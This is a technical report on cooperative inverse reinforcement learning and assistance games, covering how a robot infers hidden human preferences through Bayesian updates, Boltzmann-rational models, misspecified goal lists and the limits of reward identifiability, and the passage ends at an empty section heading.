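# What a robot can and cannot infer about human preferences in shared-reward games

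## The game and what each player observes

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot work on one task and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Researchers use the model to study how a machine could help someone whose preferences it isn't given in advance. The best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), dates from 2016.

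*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a human and a robot who cook together with bread, meat and tomatoes. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). At every step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise. The human cannot tell the robot which dish that is, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. The robot can start with bread, since both recipes need it, but it must eventually decide whether to prepare tomatoes, and its only evidence for that decision is what the human prepares.

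This report uses standard terms from the theory of sequential decisions. A *state* describes the world at one moment, which here means how many units of each ingredient are ready. An *action* is what a player does in one step, and the *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted. The *reward* is a number that scores what happened in the step. Players try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting a little less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what the player has observed. A *belief* is a probability distribution over something a player cannot see, which for this robot is the recipe. A *best response* is the policy that yields the highest expected sum of rewards given the other player's policy.

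A problem with a single decision-maker is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the decision-maker sees the state, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) if it sees only clues to the state.

### The 2016 definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the transition rule. Θ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ, which determines the true reward function. The reward for a step is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). P₀ is the prior joint distribution over the first state and θ. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

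Θ has two members in the kitchen example, but it can be far larger. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a Minecraft-like world where θ is the complete plan of a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, which allows roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

A random draw from P₀ fixes the first state and θ. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout the game. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action. Both then receive the reward and see what the other did, and the transition rule produces the next state. In some versions, the players take turns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), for example, has the human move first within each step, and the robot sees that move before choosing its own.

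### What exactly is hidden

The policies have these types, where the star means a sequence of any length:

πᴴ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* × Θ → Aᴴ

πᴿ : [Aᴴ × Aᴿ × S]* → Aᴿ

Both players know the prior and condition on the history of states and actions. The only difference between them is that the human also knows θ.

Neither player's history includes rewards, even though the definition says that both players "receive" the reward at every step. The human can calculate the reward from θ, so she doesn't need to observe it. The robot doesn't know θ, and observing rewards could reveal it. In another example from the 2016 paper, θ is a number between 0 and 1, and making p paperclips and q staples gives a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q. If the human made two paperclips and the robot observed the reward, 2θ, it could divide by two and learn θ exactly. The robot in a CIRL game therefore "receives" the reward only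 in the sense that the reward measures how good its policy is, and it never observes the reward while acting. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction. During training, a program samples θ and uses the reward to improve the robot's policy, but the policy takes only states and actions as input.

In other models, the robot does observe its reward, so something else must keep the problem from becoming trivial. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant observes its reward after each round, but θ may be different in the next one. A past reward is therefore evidence about a preference the human may no longer have. The assistant can still use the rewards to learn how to respond to each human action.

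"Partial observability" covers at least three situations in this literature. In the first, as in CIRL, the world is fully visible but the human's preferences are hidden from the robot. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) calls such an environment "fully observable" because the world state is visible, even though the true reward function is hidden from the assistant. In the second, the world itself may also be partly hidden, so that each player holds private facts about it, as in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024). In the third, the human may not yet know her own preferences. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case with a person who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Unless otherwise stated,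 this report assumes the base case, in which the world is visible and the human knows her preferences but the robot does not.

### One reward, two states of knowledge

Economists have long used the principal–agent problem to model one party acting on behalf of another. In that model, misalignment arises because the employee has their own desires, so the employer must design incentives. The robot in a CIRL game has no such desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the misalignment entirely to the difference in information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. If the robot learned θ, the two players would face an ordinary MDP over pairs of actions, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare to a single "hive mind" moving two bodies.

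The human therefore never gains by hiding θ as such, and the robot has no private aim for the human to guard against. This removes much of what makes games difficult, but the remaining problem is still not easy. Each human action both changes the world and gives the robot information about θ, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other. Control theorists and economists have studied teams with a common goal and separate information since the 1960s, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues place assistance games in that line. They also show how hard pure coordination can be. With N possible preferences, M human actions and K robot actions, even a one-step game has Mᴺ × Kᴹ pairs of policies. An efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best pair would earn, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. No efficient algorithm can guarantee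 a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers expect.

The usual measure of the harm from missing information is *regret*, the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a robot that knows θ as the benchmark. In the office-supplies example, the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, making 50 of each earns a reward of 50, while making 90 staples earns 0.51 × 90 = 45.9. A robot that wrongly concludes that the human cares mostly about staples will make 90 staples, and its regret will be 50 − 45.9 = 4.1.

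The meaning of a regret figure depends on its benchmark. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and in that pair the robot still cannot see θ. If the human has three possible actions and ten possible preferences, even the best pair cannot distinguish all the preferences. Their regret figure therefore excludes the reward lost this way, which would count if the benchmark were a robot that knew θ.

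### Watching, and treating the human as scenery

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In IRL, the robot passively observes someone performing the task, works out what reward would make that performance sensible, and acts later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning and infers a desire for coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second objection is more fundamental. IRL assumes that the human acts as if no robot were watching, which this report calls giving an *expert demonstration*. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way of showing someone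 how to make it. A person who knows that the robot is learning might slow down, or open the cupboard with the spare beans, and IRL does not account for such teaching actions.

In this game, IRL is still part of the robot's best response to one particular human policy. Suppose the human acts in a first phase and the robot acts alone in a second. If the human's policy is to give expert demonstrations, the robot's best response is to use IRL to form its belief about θ and to act on that belief in the second phase.

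Real people make mistakes, so most work softens "optimal" into *Boltzmann-rational*. Such a human picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

where Q is the expected total reward from taking a and carrying on from there, and β measures how reliably the human chooses the better action. At β = 0 she picks at random. With two actions worth 1 and 0, she takes the better one 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent of the time at β = 3. As β grows without limit she always takes a best action, splitting ties evenly. The formula leaves open what goes into Q. An IRL robot usually computes Q as if the human were alone. Malik and colleagues put the robot's future responses into it, which yields a human who errs but still takes her partner into account. Two papers can both assume a Boltzmann-rational human and disagree about whether she knows the robot is there.

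Another line of work lets the robot help from the start and simplifies the human instead. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal MDP, in which a person draws a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach on a computer. As in CIRL, the assistant shares the person's objective and sees the world and the person's actions, but cannot see the goal. The hidden-goal MDP differs from CIRL in that its tuple includes the person's policy, π, which gives a distribution over actions for each state and goal. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense" and does not react to what the assistant believes or intends, so the human becomes part of the environment. *NOPA* (2023), on helpers for the home, uses a similar setup in which the helper sees the world and infers the goal from the other agent's past behaviour.

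Once the human is treated as part of the environment, only the robot has decisions to make, and its problem is a POMDP. It can be pictured as a set of MDPs, one per goal, with the robot unsure which one it is in. The problem is still hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether the robot can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, as hard as for POMDPs in general, even when the world is deterministic. They call the cases behind the proof "quite pathological", since the person's actions give almost no hint of the goal until it is too late to use it. In more natural cases the approach works at scale. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model of a human builder by imitation, computed an approximate best response to that fixed model, and tested the pair on houses absent from training. The builder alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71 percent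 of the house. With the assistant, the builder placed or broke about 158 blocks and the pair completed 80 percent.

The simplification leaves out the human's choices. Because her policy is fixed, she cannot decide to teach the robot. In CIRL she is a second player who knows the reward, which the robot does not, and chooses her actions to maximize it for both of them.

### The coordinator

Planning for two players with different information is very hard in general. In a decentralized POMDP, each player receives private observations, so each must reason about what the other has seen and what the other believes about them. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. CIRL avoids most of this difficulty because the human's only private information is θ, which she learns once, at the start.

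Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed for control problems in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, which is the world state and all past actions, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action. The human's action should depend on θ, so the coordinator gives her a rule δ : Θ → Aᴴ, which lists one action for each thing she might want. In the kitchen the rule might be "if you want a sandwich, prepare bread; if you want soup, prepare tomatoes". The human takes the action listed for what she wants, and the coordinator sees it and updates its belief about θ.

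The coordinator is a single decision-maker who faces a POMDP. Its state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| · |Θ| of them. With up to two units of each of three ingredients, the kitchen has 27 world states and two recipes, 54 pairs in all. The theorem is that nothing gets lost in translation, and the argument is short:

- Take any pair of policies for the original game. After a given history the human's policy is just a function from θ to actions, which is a rule the coordinator could have issued, and the robot's policy yields an action that it could have issued too.
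- Take any policy for the coordinator. It uses only information that both players have, so each of them can run it in their head and carry out their own part.

POMDP theory then supplies the result that matters most for the designer. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief and can discard the history that led to it. The coordinator and the robot see the same things, so they have the same belief. Hence some optimal pair of policies has the form

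πᴿ : S × Δ(Θ) → Aᴿ and πᴴ : S × Δ(Θ) × Θ → Aᴴ

with Δ(Θ) standing for the set of possible beliefs about θ. In the usual phrase, the robot's belief is a *sufficient statistic*. Two histories that leave it in the same world state with the same belief call for the same action, however different they were.

The human's policy depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state and θ. She can keep track of that belief because she knows the prior and sees everything the robot sees. The belief affects what she should do. For example, a cook doesn't need to start with the tomatoes to signal soup if her robot already knows about it. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ, but the paper's result includes the belief. Leaving it out is a simplification, though perhaps a sensible one with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

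The human also has to know how the robot interprets her actions, and the coordinator shows why. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on sandwich and soup, and the human prepares bread. The robot becomes certain she wants the sandwich if she is following the rule above, but its odds stay even if her rule is "prepare bread in either case". What the robot can infer from the same action therefore depends on what she would have done had she wanted the other dish.

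The reduction makes the set of actions much larger. A coordinator's move consists of one rule for the human and one action for the robot, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| possible moves. Each cook has four actions, counting "do nothing", so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 moves, and ten recipes give more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoid searching over whole rules. Their algorithm fixes a plan for the robot and then calculates, for each θ separately, how the human would respond, which she can work out because she has full information. This reduces the number of moves to |Aᴿ|, though the remaining POMDP can still be very hard to solve.

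### Agreeing beforehand

No real coordinator exists, so both players must follow the same coordinator policy, and they must have agreed on it before the game began. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the optimal pair is the best the two can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human observes θ. They add that a real system must also handle coordination problems and uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

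Rationality alone does not ensure that the human and the robot agree on what her actions mean. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell builds a game with two equally likely types of person who differ only over lava: one gains from it exactly what the other loses. The human first acts in a place where lava makes no difference and at least two routes are equally good. The robot must then choose between a world with lava and one without. If the human takes the first route when she likes lava and the second when she does not, and the robot interprets the routes that way, it always chooses correctly. Swapping the meanings of the routes gives a second code that works just as well. But if the human uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot is always wrong, even though each player's strategy is part of an optimal pair.

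The players can also fail in the same game by using policies that are best responses to each other but not optimal. The human picks a route at random because neither is better, and the robot ignores the route because it carries no information. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, but the robot chooses the right world only half the time.

A designer can program the robot's half of an optimal policy pair but can only indirectly influence the person, who has probably never heard of the code. The players could instead develop a code as they play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both sides of their repeated game. The total shortfall over T rounds, relative to 63 percent of the best pair's reward, is at most roughly T^(3/4) when the players start with nothing in common, and at most roughly √T when they start with a shared table that translates sequences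 of human actions into assistant policies. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 1,000 and 100. Some of the tenfold gap may come from the proofs rather than the missing table, since the actual shortfalls could be smaller than the bounds.

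## Updating a belief about preferences from each action

In the kitchen game, the robot sees the human prepare bread and must work out what that implies about the recipe. The usual tool is Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions, which yields a probability distribution over reward functions. The procedure goes like this:

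1. The designer lists the candidate values of θ.
2. The designer gives each candidate a prior probability b(θ).
3. The designer assumes a rule by which the human chooses, such as the Boltzmann rule.
4. When the human takes action a in state s, the robot computes P(a | s, θ), the probability of that action under each candidate.
5. The robot multiplies each candidate's prior by that probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

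   b′(θ) = P(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

6. The robot acts on the new belief, which becomes the prior for the next observation.

The designer's list, prior and choice rule are assumptions, and Bayes' rule never revisits them. Most of what goes wrong later starts there.

The probability in step 4 also depends on what the robot does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) gives the example of a robot that unlocks doors in a maze while a human walks to a target. Her taking the long way round is evidence about her target only if the short way was open. The paper therefore computes the value of each human action in the environment that the robot's policy creates.

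### How much one action teaches

Suppose there are two candidates, θ₁ and θ₂, each with prior 0.5, and the human chooses between actions A and B. Under θ₁, A is worth 1 more than B. Under θ₂, B is worth 1 more than A. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 picks A with probability 0.73 if θ₁ is true and 0.27 if θ₂ is true. After seeing one A, the robot's belief in θ₁ is

0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

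With a value gap of 1, each A multiplies the odds on θ₁ by e^β, and each B divides them by e^β. Starting from even odds, three A's at β = 1 give odds of e³, about 20 to 1, which is a belief of 0.95 in θ₁.

| Assumed β | Belief in θ₁ after one A | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

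At β = 0.1 the robot needs thirty consistent choices to reach the 0.95 that three choices give at β = 1. At β = 0 the human picks at random whatever her preferences are, so her action is equally probable under every candidate and the belief stays at the prior however many choices the robot sees.

β may also be near zero for one part of a task and high for another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances, because it is hard to attend to everything at once. They give each feature of the task its own β, so that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ measures feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight. If β for the laptop is close to zero, every possible weight on the laptop explains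 her paths equally well. A robot that uses a single β for everything will instead take the variation as evidence that she doesn't care about the laptop, and its estimate of that weight will be too low.

Merker and colleagues simulate policies that do and don't optimize each feature, record how much the feature varies in each case, and compare this with its variation in the person's demonstrations. If a feature varies a lot in the demonstrations, the person may have been indifferent to it or may not have been paying attention to it, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations. So the robot names these features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

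### The paperclips game

In the table, a higher β always means faster learning only because θ₁ and θ₂ favour different actions. The office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which has a continuous range of preferences, shows what happens when several preferences favour the same action.

The human and the robot each act once. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. As before, θ is the weight on paperclips, and p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

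How well a robot can distinguish θ = 0.1, a strong taste for staples, from θ = 0.4, a mild one, after seeing a human make two staples depends on how often she makes mistakes. For a Boltzmann-rational human who considers only her own two items, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. At β = 2, she makes two staples with probability 0.80 if θ is 0.1 and 0.47 if θ is 0.4, so the observation multiplies the odds on the stronger taste by 1.7. At β = 20, the probabilities are nearly 1.00 and 0.98, so the odds hardly change. A perfectly optimal human makes two staples for every θ below one half, so the observation cannot distinguish the two values. Lapses reveal the strength of a preference because people slip more often when little is at stake.

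Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid-navigation experiment with simulated humans who chose routes partly to teach. They varied how optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest when it expected an intermediate level of optimality.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out exactly how much the robot can learn in the limit of very large β. Suppose an action is optimal under both the true goal θ* and a rival goal θ′, that k actions in all are optimal under θ*, and that m are optimal under θ′. A human who breaks ties evenly takes the observed action with probability 1/k or 1/m, so the belief in the true goal becomes

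m·b(θ*) / (m·b(θ*) + k·b(θ′))

This is always below 1. In the paper's example, the human and the robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, with two blocks left to place. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. That is the only good action for her shape (k = 1) but one of two good actions for the other (m = 2), so the robot's probability for her shape rises only from 0.25 to 0.40. The robot still thinks the other shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put a block on top, the robot would have become certain of the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's prior on the wrong shape exceeds two thirds, neither placement prevents the mistake, however rational the robot assumes she is.

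This result applies to a literal robot, which treats every action as an expert demonstration, when it observes only one action before it must commit. In a longer task, more actions could break the tie.

### Acting on the average preference

To show how the robot should use its belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the human follows a simple rule. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. The rule is only an illustration, and the two players could do better with other cut-offs.

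Under this rule, an action has probability 1 for some values of θ and 0 for the rest, so Bayes' rule just deletes the values that don't fit. Two staples leave θ uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The robot's options are then worth:

- 90 staples: 90 × 5/6 = 75
- 50 of each: 50
- 90 paperclips: 90 × 1/6 = 15

The robot makes 90 staples. If it had assumed that the human's two staples were an expert demonstration, it would have concluded only that θ was below 1/2. The mean of θ would then be 1/4, and the expected value of 90 staples would be 67.5. The robot would still have made 90 staples, but with a different belief about θ.

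The calculation uses only the mean of the belief, and a theorem in the 2016 paper, which extends a result by Ramachandran and Amir, justifies that. Once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is the one that would be best if θ were known to equal the mean. The reasoning takes three lines. Fix any policy for the robot, and let p and q be the numbers of paperclips and staples it makes on average. These numbers don't depend on θ, because θ changes neither how the world responds nor what the robot sees. The expected reward is therefore

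E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = E[θ]·p + (1 − E[θ])·q

which is exactly what the policy would earn if θ were equal to its mean. Since this is true of every policy, the best policy at the mean is the best policy overall. A robot that was certain of θ = 1/6 would do the same thing as one that thinks θ could be anywhere up to 1/3.

The equation holds because the reward is linear in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem without this condition, but they introduce it as a result about the *mean reward function*, and that version holds even when the reward is not linear. Suppose θ is the floor a passenger wants, a lift earns 1 for stopping there and 0 otherwise, and the lift's belief is split evenly between floors 2 and 8. The mean of θ is 5, a floor the passenger doesn't want. Averaging the rewards instead gives 1/2 for floor 2, 1/2 for floor 8 and 0 for floor 5. A designer can make the reward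 linear by giving each floor its own weight. Then θ is a vector with a 1 for the passenger's floor and 0 for every other floor, and its mean has 1/2 for each of floors 2 and 8 and 0 for the rest.

The theorem also requires that the robot have nothing more to learn about θ. At the start of the paperclips game, the mean of θ is 1/2 and the robot's best option, 50 of each, is worth 50. Suppose the robot can either act at once or give up 5 in reward to see the human's two items first. If she follows the rule with cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, she makes two staples a third of the time and two paperclips a third of the time, and in both cases the robot then earns 75. Otherwise it earns 50. The average is 66.7, or 61.7 after subtracting the 5. (A robot that was simply told θ would average 67.8, so seeing her two items gives it nearly all the useful information.) But a robot that plans as if θ were 1/2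 expects to learn nothing from her items, so it acts at once and gets 50.

An opposite shortcut, QMDP, has the robot plan as if θ will be revealed right after the current step, whatever the robot does. This robot also won't give up reward to gain information, because its plan assumes the information will arrive anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the assumption optimistic and "rarely tight for typical POMDPs", but they prove it is exact for a class of games in which one human action identifies the goal without any loss of reward.

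### Beliefs that move too slowly or too fast

A robot can do this arithmetic correctly and still end up with a bad belief. If the prior is too confident, the belief moves too slowly. In the two-candidate example with β = 1, if the true candidate has a prior of 0.001, seven consistent choices in a row raise its probability only to 0.52. With β = 0.1, reaching the same probability takes seventy choices. If the prior is exactly 0, no behaviour will ever change it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result is always 0.

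Such priors can come from earlier learning. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that learn first from demonstrations and then by asking which of two paths a person prefers. The standard method uses the belief from the demonstrations as the prior for the questions. If the person neglected a feature while demonstrating, that belief is misleading, and the robot uses its first questions to correct it. The paper's method instead adjusts the prior separately for each feature. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, flattens the prior on those taught poorly, and concentrates it near zero on those that look irrelevant. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard method.

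A robot that counts related actions as separate evidence updates its belief too fast. Suppose the human makes one decision and acts on it three times out of habit. At β = 1 the correct belief is 0.73, because she has made only one choice, but a robot that multiplies three probabilities reaches 0.95. It will be wrong 27 percent of the time, although its belief implies an error rate of 5 percent. The error can favour either candidate, because it exaggerates whatever the first action suggested. A designer can detect it by checking how often the robot is right when it reports 95 percent confidence.

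### When the true preference is not on the list

The most serious error occurs when no candidate is right, because then the robot can become almost certain of something false. Suppose a robot considers only two goals, which it initially thinks are equally likely, and the human's movement has probability 0.001 under the first and 0.00001 under the second. Both goals explain her movement very badly, but step 5 rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the first goal a probability of 99 percent. The small numbers before rescaling were evidence that something was wrong, but the rescaled probabilities no longer show how small they were.

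Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns when people push it. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also happens to change the cup's height above the table, which the robot tracks, so it learns to carry the cup closer to the table. They point out that keeping a full distribution over θ doesn't help, because the distribution represents uncertainty about which candidate is right but assumes that one of them is.

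Their solution is to estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. The robot works out the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push, u, and computes

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. If she wanted the cup lower and pushed straight down, u is close to u* and β̂ is large. If she pushed mostly sideways, she wasted a lot of effort for someone who cared about height, so β̂ is small and she probably had something else in mind. The robot then scales down its learning according to the probability that the push concerned something it knows about. In recorded pushes from 12 people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature.

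Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to whole demonstrations by keeping a joint belief over θ and β:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β)

where x is the path that the person demonstrates. This works because β = 0 acts as a "none of the above" option. In the example with two goals, add a third candidate under which all of 50 possible movements are equally likely, at 0.02 each. With equal priors, that candidate gets 95 percent of the belief and the false certainty disappears. (The researchers fix the length of θ, since larger weights would otherwise be indistinguishable from a larger β.)

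The researchers tested the method on 12 people who guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list of features included efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a confident and correct belief. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the belief correctly spread over all values of θ at the lowest values of β.

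Then the researchers had the person start in a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body now avoided the laptop too. From such a path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Low β reveals a missing preference only if the behaviour fits every listed one poorly, so the robot misses a preference that leads to the same behaviour as a listed one. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to grow with more expressive lists, since a robot with more candidates can nearly always find one that fits what it has just seen. They propose more varied input, because a wrong candidate may explain each demonstration separately but is unlikely to explain them all.

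In another study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it worked. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what the researchers had asked participants to teach than a fixed β did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, so the caution from estimating β seems to have done little harm.

A robot that notices a misfit can ignore the input, stop and ask, or hand back control. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) use the last option in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, where a person steers a simulated arm while the robot blends in its own commands towards the goal it infers. When they traced an optimal path to a goal missing from the robot's list, the belief in one of the known goals rose quickly to 1. That would have given the robot full control, but β̂ stayed so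 low that a robot guided by it would have left the person in charge.

They then tried the method with 11 users. On tasks missing from the robot's list, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with a standard assistant, and did about as well as with no assistant, which is the most one could hope for from a robot that doesn't know the task. The users then gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the robot learned a new candidate from them and added it to its list. With the updated robot's help, users needed less effort than without assistance. One weakness is that the method has trouble telling a very clumsy user with a familiar goal from a skilled user with an unfamiliar one.

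More recent systems build their list of candidate goals during the interaction. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents GOOD, an assistant in which a language model proposes, revises and removes candidate goals after each round of conversation. In one version, the model also ranks the candidates by picking which of two sets of goals is more likely given the dialogue, so no one has to specify a choice rule. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents BALI, which uses the person's actions as well as her words. On open-ended goals, it did significantly better than GOOD and than methods using only words or only actions.

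Another option is to have no list. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has far too many possible houses for step 4, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network to predict rewards and the human's next actions from what has happened so far, and the assistant plans with those predictions. Separating prediction from action helped. Their assistant built 27 percent of the house, while assistants trained by a standard method that learns both at once built at most 7 percent. The designer's prior is now implicit in the training houses. The test houses came from the same collection, so we can't infer from this result how the assistant would treat someone who wanted to build something quite different.

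## Preferences that no observed behaviour can tell apart

The robots in the last section went wrong because their designers gave them a poor prior, a list of possible reward functions that left out the true one, or a false assumption about how people choose. Suppose a robot knows exactly how the human chooses, considers every possible reward function, and can watch her indefinitely. It still can't learn everything about her preferences, because some reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour.

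A reward function is *identifiable* if a robot could recover it from unlimited observations of behaviour, usually apart from some stated differences. The *feasible set* contains every reward function that fits the behaviour the robot has seen.

### Two buttons and two rooms

A person stands in a hall with two buttons. The left button opens room X, and the right button opens room Y. She presses one, spends the next step in that room, and then the task ends. She does this every day while a robot watches. A reward received one step later counts 0.9 times as much (γ = 0.9).

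She presses left on 73 percent of days. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the left button must be worth 1 more to her than the right. But the robot can't tell why. She may like pressing the left button, with a reward of 1 for each press. Or she may like being in room X, with a reward of 1.11 for being there, which is worth 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 when she presses the button. Both explanations predict the same 73 percent, so watching for more days won't help the robot choose between them.

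Then someone swaps the doors, so that the left button leads to Y. A person who likes pressing left will still press it 73 percent of the time, but a person who likes X will now press it only 27 percent of the time. Ten thousand days of observation before the swap give the robot no reason to expect either rate over the other.

### A person who always chooses best

The oldest results concern a human who never makes mistakes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the basic version, the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. The derivation has three steps:

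1. Let P* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the human's policy. Let Pₐ be the same matrix for someone who always takes action a. The value V of her policy satisfies V = R + γP*V, so V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Her policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. This means that P*V ≥ PₐV in every state and for every a. The current state's reward drops out because she gets it whatever she does.
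3. Substituting for V gives

   (P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

These inequalities are linear in R and define the feasible set. For the two rooms, they reduce to R(X) ≥ R(Y), which half of all possible reward functions satisfy.

A constant reward always satisfies them. Each row of each matrix adds up to 1, so if R is the same in every state, V is too, and the left side is zero. A person who is indifferent between all states has no reason to change how she acts. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the problem as "under-constrained", since R = 0 is a solution for any policy.

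The same calculation shows that adding a constant to R or multiplying R by a positive number doesn't change behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A. If the rewards for A and B are 0 and 1 when it likes B, and −1 and 0 when it dislikes A, they differ only by a constant. But adding a constant leaves behaviour unchanged only if every course of action lasts equally long. If the person could linger in the hall, an extra reward of 1 per step would give her a reason to do so, and the robot would see the difference.

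Ng and Russell favoured the feasible rewards that make the observed policy beat its alternatives by as much as possible. If a person chooses X over Y and the designer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, this rule gives X a reward of 1 and Y a reward of −1. Rewards of 0.1 and 0 fit her behaviour equally well. The large gap comes from the rule, and the robot has no evidence that she prefers X that strongly.

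The feasible set of rewards grows if the person may act suboptimally. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes the case of a human who loses at most t compared with an optimal policy. If t = 0.5, she might always press left even though Y would be better for her by up to 0.5.

### What an imperfect person reveals

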